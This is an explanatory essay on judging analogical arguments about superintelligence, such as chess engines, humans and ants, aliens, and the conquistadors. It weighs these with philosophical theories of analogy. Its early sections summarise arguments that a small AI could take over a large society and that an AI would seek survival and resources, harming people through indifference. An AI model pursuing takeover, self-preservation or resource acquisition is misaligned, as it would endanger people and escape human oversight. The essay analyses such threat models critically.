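# Evaluating analogical arguments about superintelligence

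## The four analogies and the parts of an analogical argument

In an argument from analogy, someone notes that a less familiar case resembles a familiar one and concludes that the two are alike in some further respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), by the philosopher Paul Bartha, gives an example from pharmacology. In 1934 a researcher named Schaumann noticed that meperidine, a synthetic drug, made mice curl their tails into an S, an effect researchers had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that meperidine might also share morphine's narcotic effects, and tests on animals and then humans showed that it relieved pain.

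Such arguments are common in debates about superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks. Schaumann could check the guess in a laboratory, but nobody can yet do the same for superintelligence because no such system exists. People therefore often predict how one would behave by starting from something they already know about. Four comparisons recur: a chess engine facing an amateur, humans facing ants, the arrival of aliens, and conquistadors facing an empire.

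### The four comparisons as their users state them

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute use a chess analogy in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A person who plays against the chess program Stockfish 17 cannot predict its moves, since that would take at least equal skill, but can easily predict that it will win. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that the smarter a real-world AI system is, the harder it will be to foresee its steps and the easier it will be to foresee that it will achieve its goals. In the wider debate, people usually use the chess comparison to answer whether superior skill can overcome superior resources. The Stockfish passage does not settle that question, because both chess players start with the same pieces,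 whereas a new AI system in conflict with humanity would presumably start with far fewer resources than its opponents.

The ant comparison comes from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who answered questions from the public on Reddit in October 2015. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints the answers. A teacher of AI had asked how to discuss the danger with students who think of the *Terminator* films. Hawking replied that the real risk "isn't malice but competence", and described a person who does not hate ants but is in charge of a hydroelectric project whose reservoir will flood an anthill and drown them. The comparison concerns whether a superior being would disregard us.

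A much-quoted line comparing AI to aliens comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, a June 2020 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that building AI is "sort of like" inviting "a superior alien species to come and be our slaves forever". He was talking about moral rights, though out of context the remark sounds like a warning about danger. If AI systems have experiences, he said, keeping them under permanent control might inflict great suffering on them. He added that any such experience would probably be completely unlike a human's or an animal's, because a different kind of computation in a different kind of body would produce it. This bears on the question people more often ask about the alien comparison, which is whether AI would be a foreign mind that our knowledge of people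 and animals gives us little help in understanding.

Daniel Kokotajlo made the case from conquest in a 2020 post for the research group AI Impacts. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and set out to conquer an empire of several million. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European troops, had carried out a Portuguese plan to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo takes the three campaigns as evidence that a small group can take over a large society, and infers that a takeover by a small AI is less implausible than people sometimes think.

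### Source, target and projected feature

Philosophers call the familiar case in such an argument the source and the less known case the target. In the alien comparison, the source is a visiting alien species and the target is superintelligence. A source and a target alone do not make an argument, because the same pair can support different conclusions. The alien comparison has been used to argue that making AI might be wrong, that people should prepare for it, and that they should fear it. Russell, Hawking and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek made the point about preparation in May 2014, six years before the podcast, in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, an article for the Independent. They imagined a superior civilisation sending a message that it would arrive in a few decades. They wrote that humanity would not simply reply that it would leave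 the lights on, yet this was more or less its response to AI. In an essay of January 2024, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used approaching aliens to convey that a more powerful newcomer is frightening, whatever it turns out to want.

What differs between these arguments is the feature that the speaker carries over from the source to the target. This is the projected feature (philosophers also call it the hypothetical analogy). With that term in hand, the general form of an analogical argument is short:

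1. The source *S* and the target *T* share certain known features *P*.
2. *S* also has a further feature *Q*.
3. Therefore, plausibly, *T* has *Q* too, or something similar to *Q*.

The conclusion does not follow with certainty. The premises lend it some support, and how much depends on details that the form leaves out.

The four comparisons fit this form as follows.

| Comparison | Source *S* | Projected feature *Q* | Question about superintelligence |
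|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish against an amateur | The more skilled side wins | Can superior skill overcome superior resources? |
| Ants | A dam builder and an anthill | The stronger party harms the weaker through indifference | Would a superior being disregard us? |
| Aliens | An alien species reaching Earth | The newcomer's mind is unlike any we know | Would AI be a foreign mind? |
| Conquest | Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso | A small force gains control of a large society | Can a small group take over a large society? |

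An older example shows the remaining parts more clearly, because its target is something astronomers could observe. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued that there might be life on other planets. He noted that the planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun and receive its light, that they turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He therefore found it "not unreasonable to think" that they too have living inhabitants. In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse devised a table for arguments like this one, with a column for each case and matching features side by side. The table below follows the encyclopedia's layout of Reid's argument for Mars and adds a row of differences known from later astronomy.

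| | Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarities | orbits the sun | orbits the sun |
| | has a moon | has moons |
| | turns on its axis | turns on its axis |
| | subject to gravity | subject to gravity |
| Known differences | oceans of liquid water | no lasting bodies of water on the surface |
| Projected feature | supports life | may support life |

The economist John Maynard Keynes named these rows in 1921. The known similarities are the positive analogy, and the known differences are the negative analogy, which includes features that only the source has and features that only the target has. The neutral analogy consists of the source's features for which nobody yet knows whether the target has a counterpart. The projected feature always starts there, because there would be no need to argue by analogy about life on Mars if we already knew whether Mars had it.

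Features move between these groups as knowledge grows. The entry for the moons of Mars is an anachronism, since the astronomer Asaph Hall discovered them in 1877, ninety-two years after Reid wrote. For Reid, having a moon was part of the neutral analogy between the Earth and Mars, and Hall's discovery moved it to the positive analogy. Oceans went from neutral to negative once astronomers could see the Martian surface well enough.

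Hesse also gave names to the two directions in which one can read the table. Horizontal relations run across it, and they are the similarities and differences between source and target: the Earth has a moon, and so does Mars. Vertical relations run down a single column. They are the causal or other connections within one case, such as the connection on Earth between liquid water and life. Reid's list is almost entirely horizontal. It says that the planets are like the Earth in several ways and leaves the reader to suppose that those ways have something to do with life. Every known organism needs liquid water, so the missing oceans bear on the conclusion far more than an extra moon does, though on a plain count the moon would weigh just as much. (The next section takes up the criteria that philosophers have built on this point.)

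### The same parts in the four comparisons

The four arguments about superintelligence also depend mostly on vertical relations, and their users differ in how much they say about them. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in a footnote why skill produces wins in chess. The rules settle the consequences of every possible move, but no player can see all of those consequences, and a stronger player knows more of them. An opponent can therefore learn something about the game from a stronger player's surprising move, and what they learn is usually bad for them. Kokotajlo also spends most of his post on causes. He argues that better weapons alone cannot account for the conquests and attributes the rest to strategic and diplomatic skill, but admits that this second explanation is a non-expert's guess.

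In Hawking's dam example, the cause is clearly that the builder wants the valley for something else and gives the ants no weight. It is less obvious that anything similar would hold for an AI. In another answer from the same session, Hawking offered a reason borrowed from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro: surviving and acquiring resources help with almost any goal, so a very intelligent AI would probably seek both, and humans could lose resources they need. This is an attempt to show that the vertical relation in the source has a counterpart in the target, which a comparison with ants alone would not show.

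The positive analogy is a weaker part of all four arguments. Reid could list similarities between the Earth and the planets because astronomers had observed them. Superintelligence is hypothetical, and the only similarity it is certain to share with Stockfish, the dam builder or a technically advanced alien is the one in its definition, far greater ability than its human counterparts. The conquistadors lack even that similarity, since they were people like their opponents and had what Kokotajlo describes as a modest advantage. The neutral analogy includes what a superintelligence would want, whether there would be one or many, and what it would control at the start. Facts about present AI systems can fill some of these gaps, but only if we assume that developers will build superintelligence by similar methods.

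People who use these comparisons have themselves pointed out differences that belong on the negative side. Carlsmith remarks that, unlike the aliens in the story, AI is something "we get to build". A biologist objected to Hawking that species compete for resources because natural selection shaped them to, and that an AI would have no such history. Hawking agreed that a designed system could in principle have any goals, and relied instead on Omohundro's argument. Whether such differences undermine the analogy again depends on the vertical relations. Stockfish has no body and a conquistador does, but this matters only if having a body is part of what made the conquistador succeed.

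### Three strengths of conclusion

The conclusion of the general form is that the target "plausibly" has the projected feature. "Plausibly" can mean at least three things here: that the idea is worth taking seriously, that it is possible, or that it is probable to some degree.

An idea is worth taking seriously when there are enough initial grounds to investigate it. The chemist Joseph Priestley made an argument of this kind in 1769. A hollow charged sphere has no electrical influence inside it, just as a hollow shell of uniform density has no gravitational force inside it. Gravity weakens with the square of the distance, so Priestley suggested that electrical force does too. Many other laws were compatible with what people knew about electricity at the time, and the analogy gave a reason to test this one. Bartha points out that this kind of plausibility is not a matter of degree. It is like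 passing an initial screening, and putting a number on it distracts from the point of the argument.

The usual way to show that something is possible is a possibility proof, a case in which it did happen. Such a case doesn't show how often it would happen. Cortés's campaign proves that a few hundred invaders can end up ruling an empire of millions. It does not settle whether an AI could do so, because that depends on whether the AI would have counterparts to the things Cortés relied on, such as local allies. Not every possibility is worth taking seriously. A fair coin can land heads a hundred times in a row, but nobody should plan for it. A hypothesis can also be worth taking seriously before anyone has shown that it is possible, as Priestley's law deserved a test before anyone had shown that electrical forces could obey it.

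A claim that something is probable to some degree is a claim about how strongly one should believe it. John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion. The amount can be large. The same equations govern the flow of an ideal fluid and the twisting of a solid structure, so engineers can run water through a system of pipes and, within the limits of the idealisation, read off the stresses in a building that does not exist yet. It can also be tiny. Charles Darwin wrote in an 1860 letter that the analogy with the breeding of domestic animals and plants, together with what was known of variation and the struggle for existence, made natural selection "in some very slight degree, in itself probable". (Some historians dispute that Darwin was reasoning from the analogy in this way.)

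Mixing up the three leads people to talk past one another, as has already happened with Reid's argument. The logician Susan Stebbing found it "suggestive" and "not unplausible" because Reid concluded so little. Mill seems to have rejected it because he thought we know almost nothing about the other features of the planets that might matter for life. These views are compatible if Stebbing was judging whether life on other planets was worth considering and Mill was judging how strongly to believe in it.

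The four comparisons also vary in the strength of their conclusions. Yudkowsky and Soares make the strong claim that one can easily predict that a smarter system will reach its destination. The 2014 newspaper article needs only a much weaker claim, since a message from approaching aliens would justify preparations even if their intentions were entirely unknown. Carlsmith calls the argument from a second advanced species "very far from airtight logic" and values it as a prompt for intuition. Kokotajlo's post is harder to classify. It warns that the case studies do not "prove anything about AI", which sounds like a request for attention only, but it also concludes that a takeover is less implausible than people sometimes think, which is a mild claim about probability. The sections on chess, ants, aliens and conquest examine which of the three conclusions the evidence supports in each case,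 however strong a conclusion the original speaker intended.

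## What makes an analogical argument strong or weak

Deciding which of these conclusions an analogy supports requires a standard for judging analogies. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have proposed several, many of them to fix problems with an earlier one, and they still disagree about whether a general standard is possible.

### Counting similarities

The oldest proposal is that the more two things resemble each other, the safer it is to infer a further resemblance. Aristotle held that any shared attribute adds some likeness, and David Hume wrote in 1779 that every departure from similarity weakens the evidence in proportion. Mill thought that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, there is a probability of 0.9 that they will agree in any other, provided we know a good deal about both. So a botanist may reason this way about a newly discovered plant,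 but Reid could not do so about the planets.

Logic textbooks contain milder versions of the same advice. They teach that similarities strengthen an analogy, that differences and ignorance weaken it, and that several sources supporting the same conclusion are better than one. They also advise checking that the similarities are relevant to the conclusion. This check matters most, but the textbooks offer no method for finding out what is relevant.

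Counting similarities and differences alone permits too many inferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the bare rule, under which at least one known similarity gives the projected feature some support, and that support rises with the number of similarities and falls with the number of differences. In 1964 the philosopher Peter Achinstein described a case that defeats such a rule. The case compares the relation "has the same colour as" among swans with the relation "is congruent with" (has the same length as) among line segments. Every swan has the same colour as itself. If one swan matches another in colour, the second matches the first, and if the second also matches a third, the first matches the third. The same logical properties hold for the lengths of line segments, so swans and line segments are similar in this respect. Swans of the same colour usually gather in groups.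 Nobody should conclude, even tentatively, that line segments of the same length gather in groups, yet the rule gives that conclusion some support.

A better way of scoring similarity would not help, as *Determination, Uniformity, and Relevance* (Davies, 1988) shows with an example about birds. Suppose a red robin has legs longer than its beak and a scratch on its beak. It is reasonable to expect the next red robin to have legs longer than its beak, but unreasonable to expect the scratch. In both inferences, all we know the birds have in common is that they are red robins, so a score that measures only their similarity must rate the two conclusions equally. The inferences differ in how being a red robin bears on the feature in question.

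It is also unclear what counts as one similarity. Reid could have listed "orbits the sun" and "receives the sun's light" as one similarity or two, and the choice would change Mill's fraction. The economist Roy Harrod defended Mill's method in 1956 by treating the known properties of the source as a random sample of all its properties. But people do not collect similarities at random, since someone who favours an analogy looks for similarities and an opponent looks for differences. Walliser, Zwirn and Zwirn (2021), in *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme*, deny that two things are ever similar in an absolute sense. An apple is like a pear if the topic is kinds of plant and like a tennis ball if the topic is shape. By the same reasoning, the claim that AI is like an alien species has no definite content until the speaker says in what respect.

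In 1921 Keynes tried to justify counting similarities mathematically. He assumed that the qualities of any object fall into a finite number of independent groups. Roughly, if qualities come in a limited number of bundles, two things that share some qualities are more likely to share the bundle that includes the feature being inferred. With some further assumptions, he could prove that known similarities raise the probability of the conclusion, provided that there are no known differences. Hesse pointed out in 1966 that once the two cases have a non-trivial known difference, the similarities leave the probability unchanged. Since people hardly ever compare cases with no known differences, the theorem hardly ever applies, and it doesn't help with the chess, ant, alien or conquest comparison. Hesse later tried to improve on it by assuming that a rational person's degrees of belief have a built-in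 tilt towards generalising, but this tilt favours worthless analogies as much as good ones.

### Matching systems of relations

People accept the analogy between a battery and a reservoir although the two differ in size, shape, colour and substance, and they see that it would be no better if both were cylinders. *Structure-Mapping*, by the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983), explains this by distinguishing attributes, which belong to a single thing, as in LARGE(x), from relations, which hold between two or more things, as in COLLIDE(x, y). On her theory, an analogy carries relations, not attributes, from the source to the target. The battery and the reservoir are analogous because both store energy and release it to power something else.

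Not every relation carries over, however. In the comparison of the atom with the solar system, the sun corresponds to the nucleus and the planets to the electrons. People infer that the nucleus is more massive than the electron, as the sun is more massive than a planet, but they do not infer that the nucleus is hotter than the electron, although the sun is hotter than a planet. Gentner attributes this to higher-order relations, which hold between other relations, such as the causal link between two collisions. In the solar system, mass, distance, attraction and revolution depend on each other. If the attraction weakened, the distance would grow, and if the planet were more massive than the sun, the sun would revolve around it. The equation *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*R*² and the law that force equals mass times acceleration connect the four, and an equation of the same form, with electric charges in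 place of masses, does so in the atom. Temperature does not appear in these equations. According to Gentner's systematicity principle, people are more likely to carry over a relation that belongs to a connected system than one that stands alone.

Gentner later built a computer program, the Structure-Mapping Engine, with Brian Falkenhainer and Kenneth Forbus. It starts from written descriptions of the two cases as lists of attributes and relations. Suppose one description records that a vessel contains water, that someone has punctured it, and that these two facts together cause the water to flow out. It also records that the vessel has a lid on top. The other description records that a house contains heat, that it has a hole in the wall and that it has a roof on top. The program works roughly as follows:

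1. It pairs relations of the same kind, such as "contains" with "contains".
2. It keeps only consistent sets of pairs. Each object may have one partner, and if two relations correspond, then so must the things they relate. Here water goes with heat, the vessel with the house, and the lid with the roof.
3. It scores each consistent mapping by how much connected, higher-order structure the mapping covers, and picks the best.
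4. It completes the pattern. The source has a causal relation for which the target has no entry yet, so the program proposes that heat flows out of the house.

The lid and the roof add little because they have no connection with anything else. Hawking's dam example does well by this standard because a chain of causes leads from the builder's plan to the drowned ants, and the whole chain can carry over. The fact that an AI is not made of flesh would be only a mismatch of attributes.

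A connected system of relations can match closely across two cases and still support a bad inference. In 1993 the planetary scientist Christopher McKay noted that microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, and suggested by analogy that there might be simple life on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago than it is now, and its climate was more favourable to life, so the analogy should support life on ancient Mars more strongly than life on Mars today. But Mars today is freezing, as Antarctica is, while ancient Mars was less so. The match with present-day Mars is therefore more systematic, and the systematicity principle rates it as the stronger argument. This is a mistake because cold works against life. Antarctic microbes survive in spite of it, and the program's score doesn't distinguish shared features that hinder life from those that help it.

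Systematicity is not necessary for a good analogy either. Archaeologists often infer what an ancient object was for from its surface resemblance to objects that living people use. Potters in Peru today mark their pots so they can reclaim them from a shared kiln, and the archaeologist's best guess is that similar marks on ancient Moche pots served the same purpose. This inference is reasonable even though it rests on a match of appearances with little structure behind it.

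Gentner's defenders can answer that her theory mainly describes how people find and extend analogies, and that judging the result is a separate step. Gentner lists the checks for that step in a recent survey, *Analogy* (2025). The mapping must be structurally consistent, the inference must not contradict what we know about the target, and, if the reasoner has a goal, the inference should be relevant to it. These checks are sensible but weak when the target is unfamiliar, because we know so little about superintelligence that almost no inference about it contradicts an established fact.

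Her survey also describes experiments by Trench and Minervino (2015), who asked people to write a persuasive analogy for a given situation. Some of the situations had the same underlying structure as the plot of a popular film the participants had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% of participants used the film, compared with 30% when only the underlying structure matched. How readily a comparison comes to mind is therefore poor evidence that its relations match, which is relevant to people who have seen many films about hostile aliens or robots and are thinking about AI.

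### Causes and critical differences

The Mars case turns on whether a shared feature helps or hinders the projected one. Hesse had made this kind of connection central to her theory of scientific analogies in 1966. She set three conditions for an acceptable argument:

1. Material similarity. The source and the target must share observable features, and it is not enough that they obey equations of the same form.
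2. Causal connection. In the source, the shared features and the projected feature must be causally related, with no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of relation could hold in the target.
3. No essential difference. Nobody must have shown that the target lacks the essential properties and causal relations of the source.

These conditions rule out the swan analogy, because being the same colour as another swan has no causal counterpart among line segments. Unlike counting similarities, they also allow an argument to fail completely even when the two cases have a lot in common. But each condition excludes some good arguments. Requiring observable similarity, for example, counts against Priestley's comparison of electricity with gravity, which is valuable because the two laws have the same form.

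Franklin's argument about lightning shows that the causal condition is also too strict. In 1749 he listed twelve respects in which lightning resembled the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including the colour of the light, the crooked path, the noise and the smell of sulphur. Pointed metal attracted the electrical fluid, so he guessed that it would attract lightning too, and wrote "Let the experiment be made." He knew of no causal connection between the twelve shared features and attraction to pointed metal, but the strong correlation was enough to make the experiment worthwhile.

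A less obvious fault in Hesse's ban on essential differences is that it judges the comparison as a whole, whatever one wants to conclude from it. She held that the old analogy between heat and a fluid became unacceptable when physicists discovered that heat is not conserved, since conservation is central to the theory of fluids. Yet the same difference may ruin one argument and be harmless in another. A rectangle has two dimensions and a box has three, which seems like an essential difference, but it is still reasonable to argue from one to the other. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, of all boxes whose edges have a given total length, the cube should have the largest volume.

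Bartha developed his articulation model largely in response to these problems. He sets two conditions. The first is prior association, a clear connection within the source between the shared features and the projected feature. The second is potential for generalisation, which means we have no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection could hold in the target. The connection may be causal, but it may also be a correlation, as in Franklin's case, or a mathematical proof.

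The rectangle shows how this works, and Bartha (2020), in *Norton’s material theory of analogy*, goes through it. The prior association is the proof that the square is best. Call the sides *x* and *y*. Since the perimeter is fixed, *x* + *y* equals some constant *c*, and the area is *x*(*c* − *x*). Setting its derivative, *c* − 2*x*, to zero gives *x* = *c*/2, so the two sides are equal. The proof relies on the formulas for perimeter and area, on the perimeter staying fixed, and on a theorem about finding a maximum from a derivative. Now consider boxes. There is a formula for the total edge length and one for volume, and the same kind of theorem holds for functions of two variables. Nothing that the proof relied on is missing, so the conjecture is plausible, and the number of dimensions turns out to be harmless. (The conjecture is also true. The volume is *xy*(*c* − *x* − *y*), which is largest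 when all three edges equal *c*/3.)

In general, the critical factors are the features on which the prior association depends. Bartha uses his two conditions to test them. We must know that at least one critical factor has a counterpart in the target, and we must not know of any that lacks one. If we do know of one that lacks a counterpart, that difference is a critical disanalogy. All other differences are irrelevant, however striking.

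An argument can pass this test and still have a false conclusion. Some nineteenth-century physicists compared the light that hydrogen emits to the sound of a tuning fork, because both consist of separate frequencies. They expected the frequencies of the light to be in whole-number ratios, like those of a vibrating string. The frequencies were not, and quantum theory later explained them quite differently. Bartha still considers the argument good for its time, because its conclusion was worth investigating and nothing then known ruled it out.

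Bartha's reason for trusting arguments that pass is a kind of symmetry. Suppose we forgot enough about the source that we knew only as much about its critical factors as we now know about the target's, and no longer knew whether it had the projected feature. We should then regard the feature as a serious possibility in the source, since further inquiry might show that the source has it (as in fact it did). Our knowledge of the target now is just like our knowledge of the source in that imagined position, so we should regard the feature as a serious possibility in the target too.

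Bartha concludes only that the feature is worth taking seriously. This limit matters because the test is lenient. It excludes only the differences we know about, so ignorance makes it easier to pass. We can be sure of almost nothing about a superintelligence except its great ability. If great ability is a critical factor in the source, a comparison will usually pass unless someone can point to a difference that is already certain. Walliser and colleagues similarly complain that Bartha's criteria rest on words such as "critical" and "relevant" without a formal account of how to combine them into a definite verdict.

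### Knowing what settles the answer

Another approach is to ask what background knowledge would make an analogical conclusion certain. Todd Davies and Stuart Russell, who also compares AI to a superior alien species, worked on this in the 1980s. In their leading example, Bob and Sue both own 1982 Mustang GLX V6 hatchbacks in good condition. A dealer offers Sue $3,500 for hers, and Bob infers that he could get about $3,500 for his. But if Sue's car is red, Bob's may well be blue, even though the argument that his must also be red has the same form and the cars are just as similar.

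What Bob knows is that the make, model, design, engine, condition and year of a car determine its value. They do not determine its colour. In Davies and Russell (1987), in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, this kind of knowledge is a determination rule, and one can write it as

*Q* = *F*(*P*₁, …, *P*ₘ),

where *Q* is the value of the car and *P*₁ to *P*ₘ are the factors that fix it. Bob does not need to know the function *F*, so he need not know what any particular car is worth. He only needs to know that two cars with the same *P*₁ to *P*ₘ have the same *Q*. Sue's offer then supplies the number, and the conclusion follows with certainty from the rule and the facts about the two cars.

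The rule has to be weaker than an ordinary generalisation. If Bob already knew that all Mustangs of this type are worth $3,500, he could work out the value of his own car without the analogy to Sue's. Davies gives a simple case in which the source is needed. Suppose we assume that either every driver leaving San Francisco by the Golden Gate Bridge pays a toll or none does. We can't tell which from this assumption alone, but after seeing one driver pay, we know that the next one will too.

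Such a rule also makes it easier to choose a source. Davies and Russell describe a program that has to infer the language spoken by Jack, a British man six feet tall. It has records of Giuseppe, an Italian man six feet tall who speaks Italian, and Jill, a British woman five feet ten who speaks English. Giuseppe shares more of Jack's listed features. But the program has the rule that nationality determines native language (with an exception for the Swiss), so it searches only for someone of Jack's nationality and concludes that Jack speaks English.

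The main weakness of this approach is that we seldom have such a rule when we need one. Schaumann had no list of everything that determines whether a drug relieves pain, and one purpose of testing drugs on animals is to discover unforeseen effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that establishing a determination rule is at least as hard as justifying the original analogy. The approach still shows what someone claiming certainty would have to know. For example, drawing a certain conclusion about AI from the conquests of Mexico and Peru would require a complete list of the factors that decide whether a small force prevails.

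How anyone could learn a rule of this kind is also a puzzle. Walliser and colleagues consider the claim that either all gold objects resist acid or none does. Every gold object that resists acid is evidence for the first half, and once we believe that all gold objects resist acid, we no longer need an analogy. They solve this by stating the rule about whole families of properties, and illustrate it with an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose we open many bags from a stack and find that the marbles in each bag are all one colour, though the colour differs from bag to bag. We then have reason to believe that the unopened bags are uniform too, and a single red marble from a new bag is good evidence about the rest of it. Analogies about superintelligence likewise need a determination rule learned from many varied cases. Three conquests chosen because they succeeded are like three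 marbles from bags chosen because they were red. One would also need to look at expeditions that failed, and check whether expeditions alike in the supposed factors ended alike.

### Norton's case against general rules

John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), thinks the search for general criteria is a mistake. Deductive logic has rules that always work, such as inferring B from "if A then B" and "A". No one has found such a rule for analogy, and Norton argues that each attempt to come closer creates more work. Hesse's condition requires a theory of causation, and philosophers have several incompatible ones. Bartha distinguishes several types of connection and lists further considerations for each, five for one type alone, but at crucial points someone still has to weigh them by judgement. Norton also criticises the warnings against "false analogy" in logic handbooks. Readers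 can see that the examples are bad because they already know the truth about the cases. The warning would not have helped an early nineteenth-century scientist who thought heat was a fluid, since the analogy looked excellent at the time.

In Norton's view, an analogy is justified when a particular fact covers both cases. He calls this the fact of analogy. His clearest example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. In 1610 Galileo reported that as sunlight advanced across the moon, bright points appeared in the dark region ahead of its edge, grew, and then joined the lit area. He compared this with sunrise on Earth, when the peaks are bright while the plains below are still in shadow. For Norton, the similarity is only a convenient way to put the argument, which rests on the fact that the patterns of light and dark on both the moon and Earth are shadows cast by straight rays of sunlight.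 Galileo could equally have pointed to a person turning towards a lantern, whose nose lights up before the rest of the face.

Once we accept the fact of analogy, that shadows produce the pattern of light and dark on the moon as they do on Earth, we need only geometry to find the height of a peak. A ray of sunlight that grazes the moon at the edge of the sunlit part continues straight for a distance *d* to the peak. The ray, the moon's radius *R* and the line from the moon's centre to the peak form a right triangle, so the peak's height is √(*R*² + *d*²) − *R*. Some peaks lit up more than a twentieth of the moon's diameter beyond the edge of the sunlit part, and Galileo calculated a height of about four miles. The uncertainty lies entirely in the fact of analogy, because something other than shadows might have produced the pattern. Galileo suspected that a layer of dense vapour on the moon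 was bending light in some places.

So we improve an analogy by investigating the facts, which Norton says is what scientists do. In the 1930s physicists began to treat the nucleus of an atom as a drop of liquid. They supposed that something like surface tension holds the nucleus together, and that a nucleus with too much electric charge should break apart, as a drop would. The physicists John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf listed the similarities and differences between a nucleus and a drop, but instead of weighing the lists against each other, they calculated what the model implied and compared it with measurements. The model predicted the energy levels of the nucleus badly and the limit of stability well, so the same source and target gave a poor analogy for one projected feature and a good one for another. According to the model, a nucleus becomes unstable when the square of its number of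 protons, divided by its total number of protons and neutrons, reaches about 42. For uranium-238 the figure is 35.5, close enough to the limit to explain why it can split.

Bartha replies that this works for Galileo because Galileo had independent evidence about how light travels. In many cases, researchers hope to reach the general fact through the analogy, so they cannot use it as a premise. Someone who reasons from squares to cubes does not first need the theorem for any number of dimensions. Archaeologists have interpreted patterns in ancient rock art by comparing them with patterns that the San people of southern Africa use in religious rituals. No established fact about human beings is specific enough to justify that inference, yet the interpretation is a serious hypothesis. If Norton is right, these analogies have no warrant, and there are no useful criteria for judging most of the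 analogies people use.

This disagreement matters for superintelligence because nobody can measure a superintelligence to test a fact of analogy, as Blatt and Weisskopf could with nuclei. A strict follower of Norton would have to set aside most of the comparisons in this debate until someone established a fact that covers both cases. A middle position is that each field develops its own checklist. Archaeologists who compare ancient and living cultures ask, for example, how stable the relevant customs are over time and how closely they depend on the environment. But they developed those questions through decades of argument, with many excavations to learn from, and people who argue about superintelligence have had neither decades of argument nor many cases to study.

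### Four questions to ask of an analogy

Hesse, Bartha, Davies and Russell, and Norton disagree about theory, but they direct attention to the same place. They all care less about how much the source and target resemble each other than about what lies behind the projected feature and whether it extends to the target. One can therefore ask four questions about any of the comparisons with superintelligence, without first deciding which of these philosophers is right:

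1. What does the argument project from the source to the target?
2. What produces that feature in the source?
3. Is the thing that produces it present in the target?
4. Which differences between the two cases would break the connection?

Someone who knows fish well and sees a whale for the first time might infer by analogy that it has gills. Fish have gills because they live in water and take their oxygen from it. The argument looks plausible because whales live in water too, but it fails because they come to the surface to breathe, and an animal that gets its oxygen from the air has no use for gills. No number of further similarities in shape or movement can repair the argument.

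The first question comes first because one comparison, like the one with aliens, can hide several arguments. Each has to be judged separately, as the liquid drop model was on energy levels and on stability. If the second question has no answer, the argument is at best like Franklin's about lightning, a list of resemblances that justifies an experiment. This leaves us worse off with superintelligence than with lightning, because no one can yet do the experiment.

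The answer to the third question can be "yes", "no" or "unknown", and we should not treat "unknown" as "yes". If we know that some of what produces the feature is present but don't know about the rest, Bartha's test allows us only to take the conclusion seriously. To call the conclusion probable, we need a reason to think the rest is present too, and to call it certain, we need something as strong as a determination rule.

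On the fourth question, a difference that breaks the connection defeats the argument but does not show that the conclusion is false. For example, there may be life under the surface of Mars, even though Reid's list of similarities gives us little reason to expect it.

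## Whether such analogies are evidence or only illustration

These four questions matter only when someone offers a comparison as a reason to believe something. Comparisons can also be illustrative, meaning that they make an idea clear. A teacher who describes electric current as water flowing through a pipe wants the class to understand what a current is, and has other grounds for believing that currents exist. Schaumann's comparison of meperidine with morphine was evidential, because the resemblance was the reason for expecting the new drug to relieve pain.

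An illustration can start from something invented. Carlsmith's approaching aliens convey what it is like to await a stronger newcomer, but they are not evidence about newcomers, because imaginary aliens have only the features the speaker gives them. The conquests of Mexico and Peru happened, and anyone can count a chess engine's wins, so those comparisons could in principle be evidence. Some critics doubt that they are, and would rather drop analogies from the debate about AI. The best case for treating analogies as evidence comes from philosophers of science, most of whom were writing about physics or medicine.

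### Precedents and prior probabilities

A precedent can refute a claim that something is impossible. Suppose someone argues that an AI system could never take control of a society because humans would vastly outnumber it. The same reasoning would rule out Cortés's conquest of Mexico, which did happen, so the sceptic needs a further reason. The refutation works even though an AI system is unlike a conquistador in most respects, because the sceptic's argument relies only on numbers. It does not work against a sceptic who gives some other reason.

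A possibility proof leaves the odds open. The philosopher Wesley Salmon (1990), in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, gave analogy a role in setting them. He started from Bayes's theorem, which gives the probability of a theory *T* once we have some new evidence *E*:

P(*T* | *E*) = P(*T*) × P(*E* | *T*) / [P(*T*) × P(*E* | *T*) + P(not *T*) × P(*E* | not *T*)]

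Here P(*T*) is the prior probability, the theory's probability before the new evidence. The other terms give the probability of the evidence if the theory is true and if it is false. In Salmon's example, a factory has a new machine that makes 5,000 can openers a day, 1% of them defective, and an old machine that makes 1,000, 3% of them defective. The prior probability that an opener picked at random came from the new machine is 5/6. If the opener turns out to be defective, the theorem lowers that probability to 5/8. The defect is evidence against the new machine, but that machine is still the more likely source because it makes so many more openers.

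In the factory, the production figures supply the prior. A new scientific hypothesis has no such figures, and Salmon thought that scientists fill the gap with arguments about plausibility, including analogies. A Canadian study had found an association between large doses of saccharin and bladder cancer in rats. Because rats and humans are physiologically similar, he said, this made it considerably more plausible that saccharin in diet drinks raises the risk of cancer in humans. He suspected that arguments by analogy in science are almost always meant to establish a prior. (Later research traced the tumours to a mechanism that does not operate in humans. The hypothesis had deserved its hearing and then lost.)

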